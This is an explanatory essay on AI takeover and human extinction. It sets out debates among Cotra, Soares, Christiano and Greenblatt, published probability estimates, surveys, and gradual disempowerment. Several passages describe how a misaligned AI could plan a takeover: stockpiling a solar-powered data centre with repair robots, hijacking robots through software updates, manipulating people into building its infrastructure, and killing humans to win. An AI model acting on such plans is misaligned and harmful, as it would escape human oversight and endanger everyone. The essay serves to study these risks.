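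In a more plausible kind of accident, an enormous AI-run industry makes the Earth uninhabitable as a side effect. Greenblatt thinks industrial expansion would do this by default if AI systems held all the power and had no motive to keep humans alive. But an industry that large could probably already run without humans. If it still needed some, AI systems that wanted to survive would have reason to protect them. Accidents are therefore an exception to the argument, but the ones that seem most able to kill everyone would mostly happen after AI becomes self-sufficient.

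### Humans who use AI as a weapon

An AI that obeys its owners could also help them kill everyone. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* includes an example in which people use one or more aligned AIs to wage a war destructive enough to cause extinction. The AI's own interest in surviving wouldn't matter if it did as it was told.

The people giving the orders would normally want to survive, as most people who start wars do, and this would restrain them much as it restrains the AI systems in Cotra's argument. To give orders that led to human extinction, they would have to be suicidal or wrong about how far the destruction would spread.

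RAND's obstacle is also easier to overcome here, because human attackers could maintain the machines themselves. A small group could hide in a bunker, use AI to kill everyone else and have no children. The group could keep its computers running for as long as the killing took. Humanity would become extinct when the last member died of old age, even though AI had never been able to operate without people.

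### Living on what is left

One exception is an AI that still needs human industry but could run on existing supplies while it learned to replace human workers. Cotra gives the example of AI systems that must build robots before the power grid fails, but she doesn't estimate how long they would have.

Each thing the AI needs requires a separate comparison, because if any essential item runs out before the AI can replace it, large supplies of everything else won't help. The table combines rough figures from Cotra and Lee with the chip failure rates discussed earlier.

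| Item | How long existing stock might last | How long replacement might take |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity from the grid | Unknown, but probably the first to fail | Depends on how soon robots could maintain it |
| Robots | A week each in Lee's pessimistic example, or several years if they are durable | 10 to 20 years from a good prototype to mass use, with human help |
| Chips | 7 to 35 years until half have failed, if power and cooling continue | Possibly decades to restart the factories without their staff |

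Chips look like the smallest problem. Suppose that the AI could do all the necessary planning with 1% of the chips that existed when people died. If 10% of the remaining chips failed each year, treated as a continuous rate, it would have

$$\frac{\ln 100}{0.10} \approx 46 \text{ years}$$

before it fell below that level. This would be enough time even if the factories took 40 years to restart.

Robots are more of a problem. If half of them broke down for good each year, fewer than 1% would be left after seven years, and Lee's estimate is 10 to 20 years. That estimate may be too long, since it ends with at least 100 million robots and an AI might need only a few thousand to start making more. But it also assumes that people are around to build the factories, so it may be too short.

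An AI could lose the electricity it needs within weeks of human extinction. Robots would need the grid to recharge, so if it failed before they were ready to repair it, the AI could not use its decades' supply of chips.

An AI that planned ahead could improve its chances considerably. It might get people to build a data centre with its own solar panels and stock it with spare parts and a few thousand repair robots. Other researchers at RAND warn that a hostile AI could one day take control of millions of robots through a software update. Today's humanoid robots would be too few and too limited to help much.

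But if the plan succeeded, it may not be an exception. A population that shrank for 20 years, rebuilt its factories and then grew without limit arguably met Cotra's definition from the start, even though nobody could have known it. If the plan failed, the AI would simply have miscalculated or taken a risk that didn't succeed.

The possibility that an AI could run on stored supplies weakens self-sufficiency as a warning sign more than it weakens the logic of Cotra's argument. People could still be working in every mine and chip factory when an AI decided it had stored enough to manage without them, so anyone waiting for the last human job to disappear would see nothing unusual.

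### How far the argument holds

Cotra is right about the case that concerns her most, in which misaligned AI systems with long-term aims take over and deliberately kill everyone. Such systems would have a strong reason to become self-sufficient first, and once in control they could usually wait until they were. Her more cautious wording in the conversation with Lee, that self-sufficiency "seems like a requirement", fits this case well. But self-sufficiency isn't required for every extinction that AI might cause. A suicidal AI or a suicidal group of people could in principle kill everyone before AI was self-sufficient, and so could an AI that was wrong about its own abilities, though RAND's work suggests that all of them would find it hard to reach the last survivors.

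An AI population could be self-sufficient without killing anyone. It might obey its owners, or rule over people and leave them alive. RAND lists the ability to operate without human maintainers separately from the objective of causing extinction, and an AI could have the first without the second.

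## How often would a takeover end in extinction?

AI systems that had taken over the world and no longer needed human labour might still leave people alive. How likely they are to do so is a matter of conditional probability. Out of all the cases in which AI takes over, in what share does every human then die because of it? In symbols,

$$P(\text{extinction} \mid \text{takeover}) = \frac{P(\text{takeover and extinction})}{P(\text{takeover})}.$$

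The share of takeovers that would end in extinction determines how many a forecaster would miss by counting only extinctions. If the share were 5%, the forecaster would miss 19 takeovers out of 20, and if it were 100%, none. Published guesses range from less than a quarter to nearly 100%, mostly because of disagreement about whether AI systems that held all the power would care about people even very slightly.

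### Why an indifferent AI would kill everyone

In an online essay, *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that an AI indifferent to people would still kill us, because living things contain energy. An AI with almost any large goal could reach it a little sooner by burning forests, crops and people for fuel.

The Sun holds vastly more energy than life on Earth, but Soares says that the AI would use both, as long as living things yielded more energy than it spent collecting them. Surrounding the Sun with solar collectors would be enough to kill us anyway, because Earth would freeze.

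He also thinks survivors would be a risk to the AI, because people who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival. He thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching them forever.

He also doesn't expect our usefulness to save us. We keep cows partly because we can't yet turn their matter into something we want more. The number of horses fell sharply after cars were invented, and many of the remaining horses are alive because somebody likes them. An AI that was good enough at rearranging matter could make a better worker or trading partner out of our atoms, so we would survive only if it liked having us around.

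All this is about an AI with no concern for us at all, as Soares repeats several times in the discussion under his essay. To conclude that everyone will die, he also needs the premise that real AI systems will have no such concern. He believes this because he thinks making an AI care even a tiny bit about people, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as making it fully share our aims. But the essay doesn't defend that premise in any depth.

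### What it would cost to spare us

Paul Christiano replied under *But why would the AI kill us?* that Soares should have asked how much an AI would gain by killing people. He guessed the gain would be between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources the AI could eventually have.

For AI systems, the main disadvantage of sparing us would be delay. If they built up industry as fast as they could, they would wreck the climate and kill many people as a side effect. Christiano guessed that keeping Earth livable would slow them down by something like a month. Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, also thinks the delay would probably be under a month and very likely under a year.

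A month's delay matters little because nearly all the resources in question are in other stars and galaxies. The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, so a late start loses some of them, but this happens over billions of years. Ten billion years is 120 billion months. The fuel in living things matters little too. Soares roughly recalls that burning a patch of forest or grassland yields about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same area.

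Keeping us alive would take so small a share of an AI's resources that a very weak preference for it would be enough. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year in total, and that people would happily spend far more than that on protecting the environment or honouring gods they don't believe in. He expects AI systems to have messy preferences, including some about the civilisation that made them. He could imagine putting the chance that they care about it a little as low as 50%, but not as low as 10%.

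Greenblatt adds that an AI could keep people alive without preserving the planet, for example by boiling the oceans and keeping everyone in a shelter. Preserving Earth as well would take more of the AI's resources, though probably still less than a billionth.

An AI might also spare us because it expects something in return. It might expect to meet aliens who would reward it for keeping us alive. More speculatively, it might engage in *acausal trade*, in which two parties who can never communicate each do what the other wants because each can predict how the other reasons. Or it might suspect that it is in a simulation whose makers would reward it for kindness.

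One reader of the notes from Redwood Research described what slight concern would look like in numbers. Suppose that an AI loses one unit of value for every human it kills. It gains 1,000 units from a star that it uses for its own purposes, but only 10 from a star that it gives to humans. Killing 8 billion people would then cost it as much as losing

$$\frac{8{,}000{,}000{,}000}{1{,}000} = 8 \text{ million stars}.$$

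This AI would give up the whole solar system rather than kill us. It would not hand over any star that we could live without, because it would lose 990 units for each one. People would survive but have almost no share in the future, so this would be a takeover without extinction.

### Objections to the cheapness argument

The reader who proposed this example thinks such an AI is unlikely. He puts the chance that AI systems would care even a little about humans at 10–15% at most, and most of that comes from possible dealings with aliens. He gives only about a 1% chance that an AI would come to care through training. He argues that many parts of alignment would have to go right for an AI to value actual humans, and that an AI aligned that well would not have taken over.

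He is right that a takeover is evidence of badly failed alignment, so AI systems that take over are less likely to care about us than AI systems in general. But that doesn't bring the chance that they care down to 1%. An AI needs to care about us a great deal to give up power when we ask, but only slightly to leave us alive when doing so takes up a billionth of its resources. Many systems could fall between those two levels.

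Another worry is that the AI would care about the wrong thing. Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI would value something *like* humans, but he expects it to replace us with a version that suits it better. He compares this to people who preserve a wilderness but change it so that wild animals suffer less. Another commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* thinks that AI systems might instead learn a general respect for existing beings from human culture. Such an AI would not want to create or improve people, but it would avoid harming those who already exist.

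Christiano thought that war between AI systems was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. A delay of a few days to spare humans would matter very little to AI systems as a whole, but it might make one of them lose a war. Each side might then strip the Earth of resources as fast as it could, even if they would all have preferred to spare us. Soares expects one AI to gain a decisive lead so quickly that long fights over resources never happen. If he is right, extinction through such a war is much less likely.

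Greenblatt lists other reasons slight concern for humans might not be enough. The AI could be so impatient that a month's delay seems like a large loss. It could also neglect to save us. Human organisations are bad at pursuing small aims that need few resources but are unrelated to their main work, and AI systems might be too.

The argument that sparing humans would take very little of an AI's resources has held up fairly well, and Soares didn't contest Christiano's figures in his replies. The open question is the psychology of AI systems that nobody has built. The small amount of resources involved also makes slight dislike more dangerous, since an AI that mildly preferred a world without people could bring one about with almost no sacrifice.

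### Greenblatt's estimate, cause by cause

In the same 2025 notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt puts numbers on these considerations, broken down by what would kill people after a takeover.

| Cause of death | Chance that it kills a large share of people | Chance that it kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| An active wish to kill or drastically alter people | 8% | 4% |
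| The takeover itself | No figure, but about 25% of people die on average | 5% |

For industrial expansion, he starts with an 85% chance that AI systems have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough. This gives

$$0.85 \times 0.80 = 0.68,$$

or about a 70% chance that slight concern exists and works. He then raises the chance of survival a little. There is perhaps a 30% chance that the AI cares much more than slightly, and some AI systems might not want rapid growth at all. That leaves about 25% for a disaster in which industry kills a large share of people, and he thinks everyone would die in more than half of those cases.

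An AI could actively want to harm people if training, in which humans are very prominent, gave it strong and strange preferences about us. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, partly because he expects that an AI that reflected on its aims would settle on less specific ones.

How many people a takeover itself kills depends on how strong the AI is. A weak AI might have to kill most people to be sure of winning, for instance with a pandemic, while a very strong one might hardly need to kill anybody. Failed takeover attempts by other AI systems could also cause many deaths. But an AI that needed human allies for a while would have a reason to kill fewer people.

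The three chances of extinction add up to 24%, which he rounds to about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he estimates that about 35% of people die on average. The expected share of people who die is therefore

$$(0.25 \times 1) + (0.75 \times 0.35) \approx 0.51,$$

or about half. This is an average over very different outcomes, and a typical takeover need not kill half of humanity. On these figures, one takeover in four kills everyone, and the others might range from almost bloodless to nearly total.

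Greenblatt's estimate depends mostly on the 85%. If we replace it with the sceptical reader's 15%, the chance that slight concern exists and is enough falls from about 70% to 12%. Greenblatt expects industrial growth to kill everyone by default, so his method would then give a chance of extinction of something like 80% or more.

His guesses have also changed. In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he first gave a 50% chance that an AI takeover kills more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that an AI that does this kills everyone, which implies a 33% chance that a takeover ends in extinction. He later cut the 50% to about 20%. If the two-thirds still held, the chance of extinction would be about 13%. The 25% in his notes is roughly midway between the two.

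### Estimates near 90% and above

Another reader of Greenblatt's notes expects a takeover to kill about 89% of people on average. He thinks a takeover would rarely kill an intermediate share of the population. People who saw the oceans start to boil would fight back, and either they would win early or the AI would exterminate them to end the threat. He also argues that hospitals, armies and power grids keep deaths low until they fail, and then deaths rise very fast. He compares this to airliner accidents, saying that most kill nobody but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

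The analogy is imperfect because people live on every continent, unlike passengers who share one fuselage. RAND's study found that reaching the last isolated survivors would be the hardest part of causing extinction. The reader's argument better explains why a takeover might kill billions than why it would kill the last few thousand. His worst category includes cases where a tiny fraction of humanity survives in something like a zoo.

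His 89% also depends on what he counts as a takeover. He gives a 29% chance of extinction or the zoo, an 8% chance that superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. He doesn't show how he gets from there to 89%, but the numbers fit if only the first two outcomes are takeovers and about half of humanity dies in the second:

$$\frac{0.29 + (0.08 \times 0.5)}{0.29 + 0.08} \approx 0.89.$$

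This doesn't allow for a takeover that kills hardly anyone. If 10 of the 63 percentage points are cases in which AI systems take control but kill almost no one, the expected share of deaths given a takeover falls to 0.33 / 0.47, or about 70%, although he still expects the same number of people to die.

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They conclude that if anybody builds superhuman AI with present methods, everyone will die. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, they argue that AI capabilities won't stop at the human level and that the goals developers specify in training won't remain the ones that matter. They also argue that engineers can't inspect what modern AI systems are planning, because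 engineers grow these systems rather than design them.

The title is about what follows from building superhuman AI, not from a takeover, but on this view the takeover and the deaths are practically one event. Soares was a little less absolute in the earlier discussion. He said he could not rule out with high confidence that humanity would get some small future, perhaps in an alien zoo or a computer built from an asteroid. But he thought every plausible future would pass through something he would call death, and he counts an AI that destroys our bodies and sells our brain scans to aliens as having killed us. Greenblatt also counts forced uploads as deaths, so part of the gap between 25% and nearly 100% may come from how likely each thinks such strange rescues are, but most of it comes from the disagreement over slight concern.

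One commenter told Soares that the difference matters for honesty, because most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. The commenter argued that calling those deaths nearly certain when they are not would mislead people, as a climate activist would by claiming that missing an emissions target will soon kill everyone.

### Christiano's figures from 2023

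Christiano published a list of personal estimates in 2023. By "powerful AI" he meant AI that can make human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Probability | How it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% from AI that humans build, 7% from smarter AI that those systems build later |
| Most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive wars |
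| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% deaths without a takeover, 15% other failures, such as a permanent dystopia |

The 11% does not appear in the last row because it is already part of the 22% for takeover.

He used "most humans" to mean more than half, so a disaster that killed 5 billion people and left 3 billion would count. His figures therefore give only an upper limit on the probability of extinction after takeover. He gave takeover a 22% chance, including an 11% chance of a takeover in which most humans die. Everyone can die only in cases where most people do, so over the ten years he considered, his chance of extinction given a takeover could be at most 50%. Greenblatt's 25% is below that limit.

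Most people could also die without an AI takeover. Christiano puts the probability that most people die at 20%, and 9 of those 20 percentage points come from scenarios with no takeover.

He warned readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure. He said he might answer 33%, 50% or 66% to the same question on different days. Only the 15% estimate had much to do with his work at the time, and he advised people not to defer even to that.

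Other writers have sometimes confused Christiano's categories. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, say that p(doom) typically refers to human extinction this century and give his figure as about 50%. The closest number on his 2023 list is 46%, which includes takeovers that billions of people survive and futures in which AI never takes over.

Growiec and Prettner's own framework shows how much a single figure can hide. They write

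$$p(\text{doom}) = p_1 p_2 \left[p_3 + (1-p_3)p_4\right],$$

where $p_1$ is the chance that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives, $p_2$ the chance that it then takes over, and $p_3$ the chance that an AI in charge is misaligned. If it starts out aligned, $p_4$ is the chance that it later goes wrong and can't correct its aims. The part in square brackets is the chance of doom given a takeover.

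If all four probabilities are 50%, a takeover has a 25% chance of happening and leads to doom 75% of the time, so p(doom) is about 19%. If instead $p_1$ is 100%, $p_2$ is 80%, and the other two are 10% each, a takeover has an 80% chance of happening but leads to doom only 19% of the time, so p(doom) is about 15%. The totals are close even though the underlying probabilities are very different. Growiec and Prettner offer such values only as illustrations. Their "takeover" includes rule by AI that serves humans well, and their "doom" includes permanent disempowerment, so the term in brackets isn't the chance that a takeover ends in extinction.

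### More recent personal estimates

Christiano seems more worried about the near future than he used to be. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. Christiano was talking about control, not deaths, and gave no new percentage there.

In a 2026 online discussion, Buck Shlegeris, Greenblatt's colleague at Redwood Research, put the chance of a takeover within ten years at about 35%. He said he mostly agreed with Greenblatt about what would follow. Together, those views imply roughly a 9% chance of a takeover in that period that ends in extinction.

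Most of the figures in the news in September 2026 were direct estimates of the chance of extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he personally thought the chance of AI killing all humans was "&gt;10% within the next decade". The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% was not an unreasonable estimate, according to International Business Times, but added that nobody knows how to estimate it. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gives at least 10%, a figure he finds absurdly high.

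*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50% without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. These estimates can't be ranked because their timeframes and assumptions differ.

An estimate of extinction risk also limits how low an estimate of takeover risk can be. If someone puts the chance of extinction within a decade at 10%, accepts Greenblatt's 25% chance that a takeover ends in extinction, and thinks AI could kill everyone only after taking over, they must put the chance of a takeover at 40% or more, since 0.10 / 0.25 = 0.40. Anyone who accepts that reasoning but finds 40% far too high has to lower the 10% or raise the 25%.

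Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that numbers like Hubinger's sound scientific but have no data behind them. The objection applies to every estimate in this section. The estimates are mainly useful for showing what a person believes and whether those beliefs are consistent. Even then, details are easily lost, as when Shendruk quotes Hubinger's "next decade" correctly but then restates it as destruction by 2030.

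### What surveys ask, and what people think they are answering

Surveys gather many more opinions, but the best-known question doesn't separate extinction from disempowerment. According to its *FAQ*, the research project AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It asks them for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

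A researcher who gives 18% to extinction and nothing to other kinds of disempowerment would answer 18%, and so would one who gives 2% to extinction and 16% to a permanent and severe loss of power that people survive. Their answers would be identical, so the survey can't show how often its respondents expect a takeover to end in extinction.

In the 2023 round, the median answer to this question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a higher median, 10%, for another version of the question, which asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control AI. This is strange, because losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but naming a cause seems to have led respondents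 to give the outcome a higher probability. Depending on the version, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

The project collected its newest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that the median for the main question had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. When the project pooled 1,489 answers to three versions of the question, the mean was 18.2%, and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that a quarter of respondents answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more.

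Only about a tenth of the researchers the project invited replied. Portfolio also notes that the sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences the project drew its list from. The answers were more than 18 months old when they appeared.

Headlines often leave out the half of the question about disempowerment. The Washington Examiner reported the 2023 results under the headline *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024). Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the question itself for framing AI as a threat to the species.

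Specialists read such wording differently. In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting on existential risk asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 people who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. One respondent put the chance of extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another didn't count humans as disempowered if their considered preferences still had a major influence on the future. A third asked how much control most people have over their time even today.

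The word "doom" is no clearer. In *quick polls on agi doom*, an online poll from December 2025, about 80% of the 21 people who answered did not count disempowerment as doom. But one commenter said that even a bloodless AI takeover in which human welfare rose quickly would be doom if it kept humans from settling space. The poll is far too small to show what people in general mean, but it shows that people in the same conversation can disagree about whether a takeover without extinction counts as doom.

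More Americans think AI is likely to escape human control than think it is likely to destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults. In it, 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control, and 53% that it would destroy humanity, so at least a tenth of the sample thought loss of control was likely without thinking the same of destruction. These figures are shares of people who call an outcome likely, not probabilities, so dividing 53 by 63 would not give the chance of extinction after a takeover.

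Estimates also depend on who is asked. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience of an event at Harvard answered a version of the AI Impacts question. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times that of the AI researchers in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend, and the organisers had added a remark about AI development continuing "unimpeded", so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the wording. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the question to 241 AI models. Their answers, like the human ones, combine extinction and disempowerment.

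The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, avoids the problem by counting survivors. Its 2022 forecasting tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining alive. This is slightly broader than literal extinction. If 4,000 people survived on remote islands, the Institute would count that as extinction, but Greenblatt would not. According to a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr, the Institute asked in spring 2026 about a lesser catastrophe, in which AI kills at least 10% of the world's population. That could leave more than 7 billion people alive.

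Readers misunderstand some estimates because of their wording, but even forecasters who share a definition with a clear threshold can disagree enormously. In the tournament, excluding seven people who answered zero, the middle 90% of estimates for extinction by AI before 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37%.

### How long after the takeover?

A probability of extinction also needs a period. Greenblatt allows 300 years after the takeover and Christiano ten years after powerful AI, while the main AI Impacts question sets no limit. Growiec and Prettner describe the whole course of the risk with one formula. If $m(t)$ is the hazard, meaning the yearly rate at which humanity risks extinction at time $t$, then the probability that humanity is still alive $t$ years after a takeover is

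$$M(t) = e^{-\int_0^t m(s)\,ds}.$$

The integral adds up all the hazard since the takeover. If the hazard stays at 1% a year, the total after a century is 1, and

$$M(100) = e^{-0.01 \times 100} = e^{-1} \approx 0.37.$$

The human species would have about a 37% chance of surviving the century and a 5% chance of surviving Greenblatt's 300 years. With a constant hazard $m$, the expected time until extinction is $1/m$, which here is 100 years.

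His 25% corresponds to a much lower average hazard, about 0.1% a year over three centuries. But the same 25% could also come from a hazard of about 2.9% a year in the first decade and none afterwards. People living 50 years after the takeover would still be at risk in the first case but not in the second.

The hazard could also grow. Growiec and Prettner consider an economy under AI rule whose side effects, such as pollution, become more dangerous as it expands. If the hazard starts at zero and rises by 0.02 percentage points every year, humanity's chance of surviving a century is again 37%. Its chance of surviving two centuries is only about 2%, compared with 14% under a constant hazard of 1% a year. In another of their cases, an AI keeps people alive, with no risk of extinction, until it discovers a technology that lets it do without something they need, which makes extinction certain.

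Self-sufficiency could have a similar effect, because AI systems would no longer have to keep human workers alive. Suppose that they became self-sufficient after 30 years, and that the risk of extinction was 0.1% a year before then and 2% a year afterwards. Humanity would have a 97% chance of surviving the first 30 years but only a 24% chance of surviving all 100, so anyone who judged the danger by the first three decades would badly underestimate it.

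## Which outcomes does each definition include or exclude?

In the last example, AI systems rule for 30 years while they still need human workers. Everyone who survived the takeover could live through those years, and the AI population isn't yet self-sufficient, so the example meets only the control criterion. The table below applies all three criteria to ten cases. A "yes" in the last column means AI systems decide the course of civilisation, which is a takeover only if humans haven't validly granted them that power.

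| Case | Self-sufficiency: could the AI population go on without humans? | Extinction: has AI caused the death of all humans? | Control: do AI systems decide the course of civilisation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sufficient AI systems kill everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI systems hold all power and do all the work, and people live on under their rule | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI systems rule but depend on human workers they direct | No | No | Yes |
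| A fully automated economy obeys humans | Yes | No | No |
| Someone uses AI to make a weapon that kills everyone, and the AI systems then fail | No | Yes, if helping to make the weapon counts as causing the deaths | No |
| People slowly lose influence as institutions stop needing them | Only late in the process | Only in the worst version | Yes in the end, but with no clear date |
| A small group seizes power with AI | Depends on how much of industry is automated | No | No |
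| Humans hand over power willingly or by fair trade | Depends on how much of industry is automated | No | Yes, but with a valid grant |
| Humanity survives only as digital minds | Depends on who maintains the computers | Depends on whether digital minds count as living humans | Depends on who rules |
| A rogue deployment controls one company | No | No | No |

The three criteria clearly agree only in the first and last rows.

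### AI rulers that need workers, and machines that obey

The outcomes in the second and third rows could feel much the same to the people living through them, because nobody can vote the AI systems out in either case. Only the self-sufficiency criterion distinguishes them.

But it could matter a great deal to people whether their rulers needed them. Human rulers have always needed workers, soldiers and taxpayers, and this has often forced them to give something in return. English kings had to ask parliaments for money to fight wars, and parliaments used this to gain power. AI rulers who depended on human labour might face similar pressure, and the "yes" in the last column assumes that they could resist it.

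Workers would find it harder to use this power in the society that Cotra and Lee discussed, where people follow instructions through earpieces. Each worker might know only their own task, while the AI knew everyone's. To organise a strike, the workers would have to find out which jobs mattered most and agree to stop doing them, without using any phone or network the AI could monitor.

The fourth row describes the reverse case, in which machines do everything, including running the armies, but obey people. Cotra argues on Planned Obsolescence that the machines could easily take over if they wanted to, so the "no" in the last column assumes that a takeover requires using that power. Bales notes one way AI systems might avoid having even that ability. Those that cared about people could set up institutions that limited what any of them could do to us.

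### Losing influence without a fight

A gradual loss of human influence is hard to classify because nobody seizes power, and whether it fits a given definition changes as it proceeds. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) start by asking why markets, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. It is partly because people steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also need human work and cooperation, so one that treats people too badly weakens itself. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

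In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. People earn money by working and spend it on things they want, which gives businesses a reason to make those things. If AI does the work, money stops going mainly to workers. Companies that keep people in charge lose to faster competitors that don't. People also have less reason to spend years learning to do something that AI may soon be able to do, so there are fewer skilled workers and companies rely on AI even more.

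Governments depend on people too. They need taxpayers to fund them, officials to carry out their policies, and soldiers and police, who can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that no longer needs these people to a *rentier state*, a country that lives on income such as oil revenue. Such a state can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and has less need to listen to everyone else. A government that taxed AI companies and used automated police might also detect planned protests and prevent them. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems to write laws and explain existing ones.

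So far, even harmful ideas have spread only through people, so an ideology that ruined the communities that adopted it would tend to disappear with them. If AI systems created and passed on most culture, an ideology hostile to humans could last without human followers.

Using one of these systems to repair another might make the problem worse. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income to replace lost wages. But people would then depend on the government for their living, while the government would no longer need their work or taxes. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of replacing more people.

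Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two results. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be rich but control a shrinking part of the economy. Suppose that the economy grows 200-fold while humanity's share of income falls from 100% to 1%. Humanity's total income would still double, since

$$200 \times 0.01 = 2.$$

In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs. If AI companies' demand for land and energy made food and housing four times as expensive, someone whose income had doubled could buy only half as much of them as before. If prices rose high enough, people could starve in a booming economy, and Kulveit and colleagues think the process could plausibly end in human extinction.

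None of this requires AI systems to seek power or disobey anyone. Each system could do exactly what its owner asked, and the owners' separate decisions could still add up to an outcome nobody chose. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, an online commentary, points out that the process is gradual only compared with a sudden takeover and might take just a few years.

One version of this story eventually meets all three criteria. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control of the Earth to AI and die out as a result. He expected companies to automate enough industries to sustain an economy without humans, and thought the last people would most likely die in the 2040s, from causes such as pollution or war. The control criterion could be met first, then self-sufficiency and finally extinction.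 A definition based only on extinction would not count this as a takeover until everyone had died.

Whether the slow route is a takeover depends on the definition. Bales excludes it because AI systems don't actively seize power. Carlsmith's fifth step also excludes it unless some of the systems seek power in unintended ways. Under the broader definition in terms of decisive power, it depends on whether people validly granted that power. Agreeing to each step, such as a ministry buying software to draft its budget or a bank buying software to approve its loans, isn't the same as agreeing that AI systems should run the country, especially if people can't undo the purchases once they see the result.

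### Doubts about the slow route

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, accepts that most people could lose power this way but doubts that everyone would. People would stop earning wages, but some would still own companies, land and computers. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to human owners. If they did, competition might push their wages down to little more than the cost of running them, because anyone could make more AI workers. Governments could also tax those wages at over 50%.

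The same argument applies to culture. AI systems might make most films and books, but humans would decide which ones sold if they had most of the money. Others would see that some people had let AI companions or addictive videos ruin their lives, and would copy those who did well instead.

The notes also discuss how the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would lose their power. Those leaders could ask truthful AI advisers what was about to happen to them, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement. The notes therefore offer a guess that a future in which *all* humans lose power even though developers have solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

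Accepting these objections would move many slow scenarios to a different row of the table. If a small number of owners and officials kept control, humans would still decide the course of civilisation, so the entry in the last column would be "no", even though most people would have lost their influence.

But owning something doesn't guarantee control of it. If an AI system manages a billionaire's investments and the billionaire can't tell whether its reports are accurate, the billionaire still legally owns the money. Whether they control it depends on whether they could find out what the system was doing and stop it. The notes assume that AI is truthful and represents its owner's interests, which is a much stronger assumption than that it won't rebel. Even with good advice, leaders may not act on it. Governments have had detailed scientific advice about climate change for decades and still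 find it hard to cooperate.

The same notes describe a version of the slow route that their author found more convincing than expected. About 20 leading AI companies compete, and customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down distant risks. People come to think it's fine for AI systems to spend resources on projects of their own, however pointless. Those who object use less AI and start fewer AI companies, so their share of the world's wealth shrinks. The AI systems in this scenario are slightly misaligned but don't seek power. The notes add that this might not last, because people would also use millions of very capable AI systems to work on alignment, and those systems might fix the problem.

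Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that gradual scenarios include social reactions that speed up the decline but none that slow it down. People would argue about what was happening, form movements and fight back, and others would organise against them. He thinks serious conflict could start before AI can replace anyone, because people expect it to, just as a bank can fail when enough customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money.

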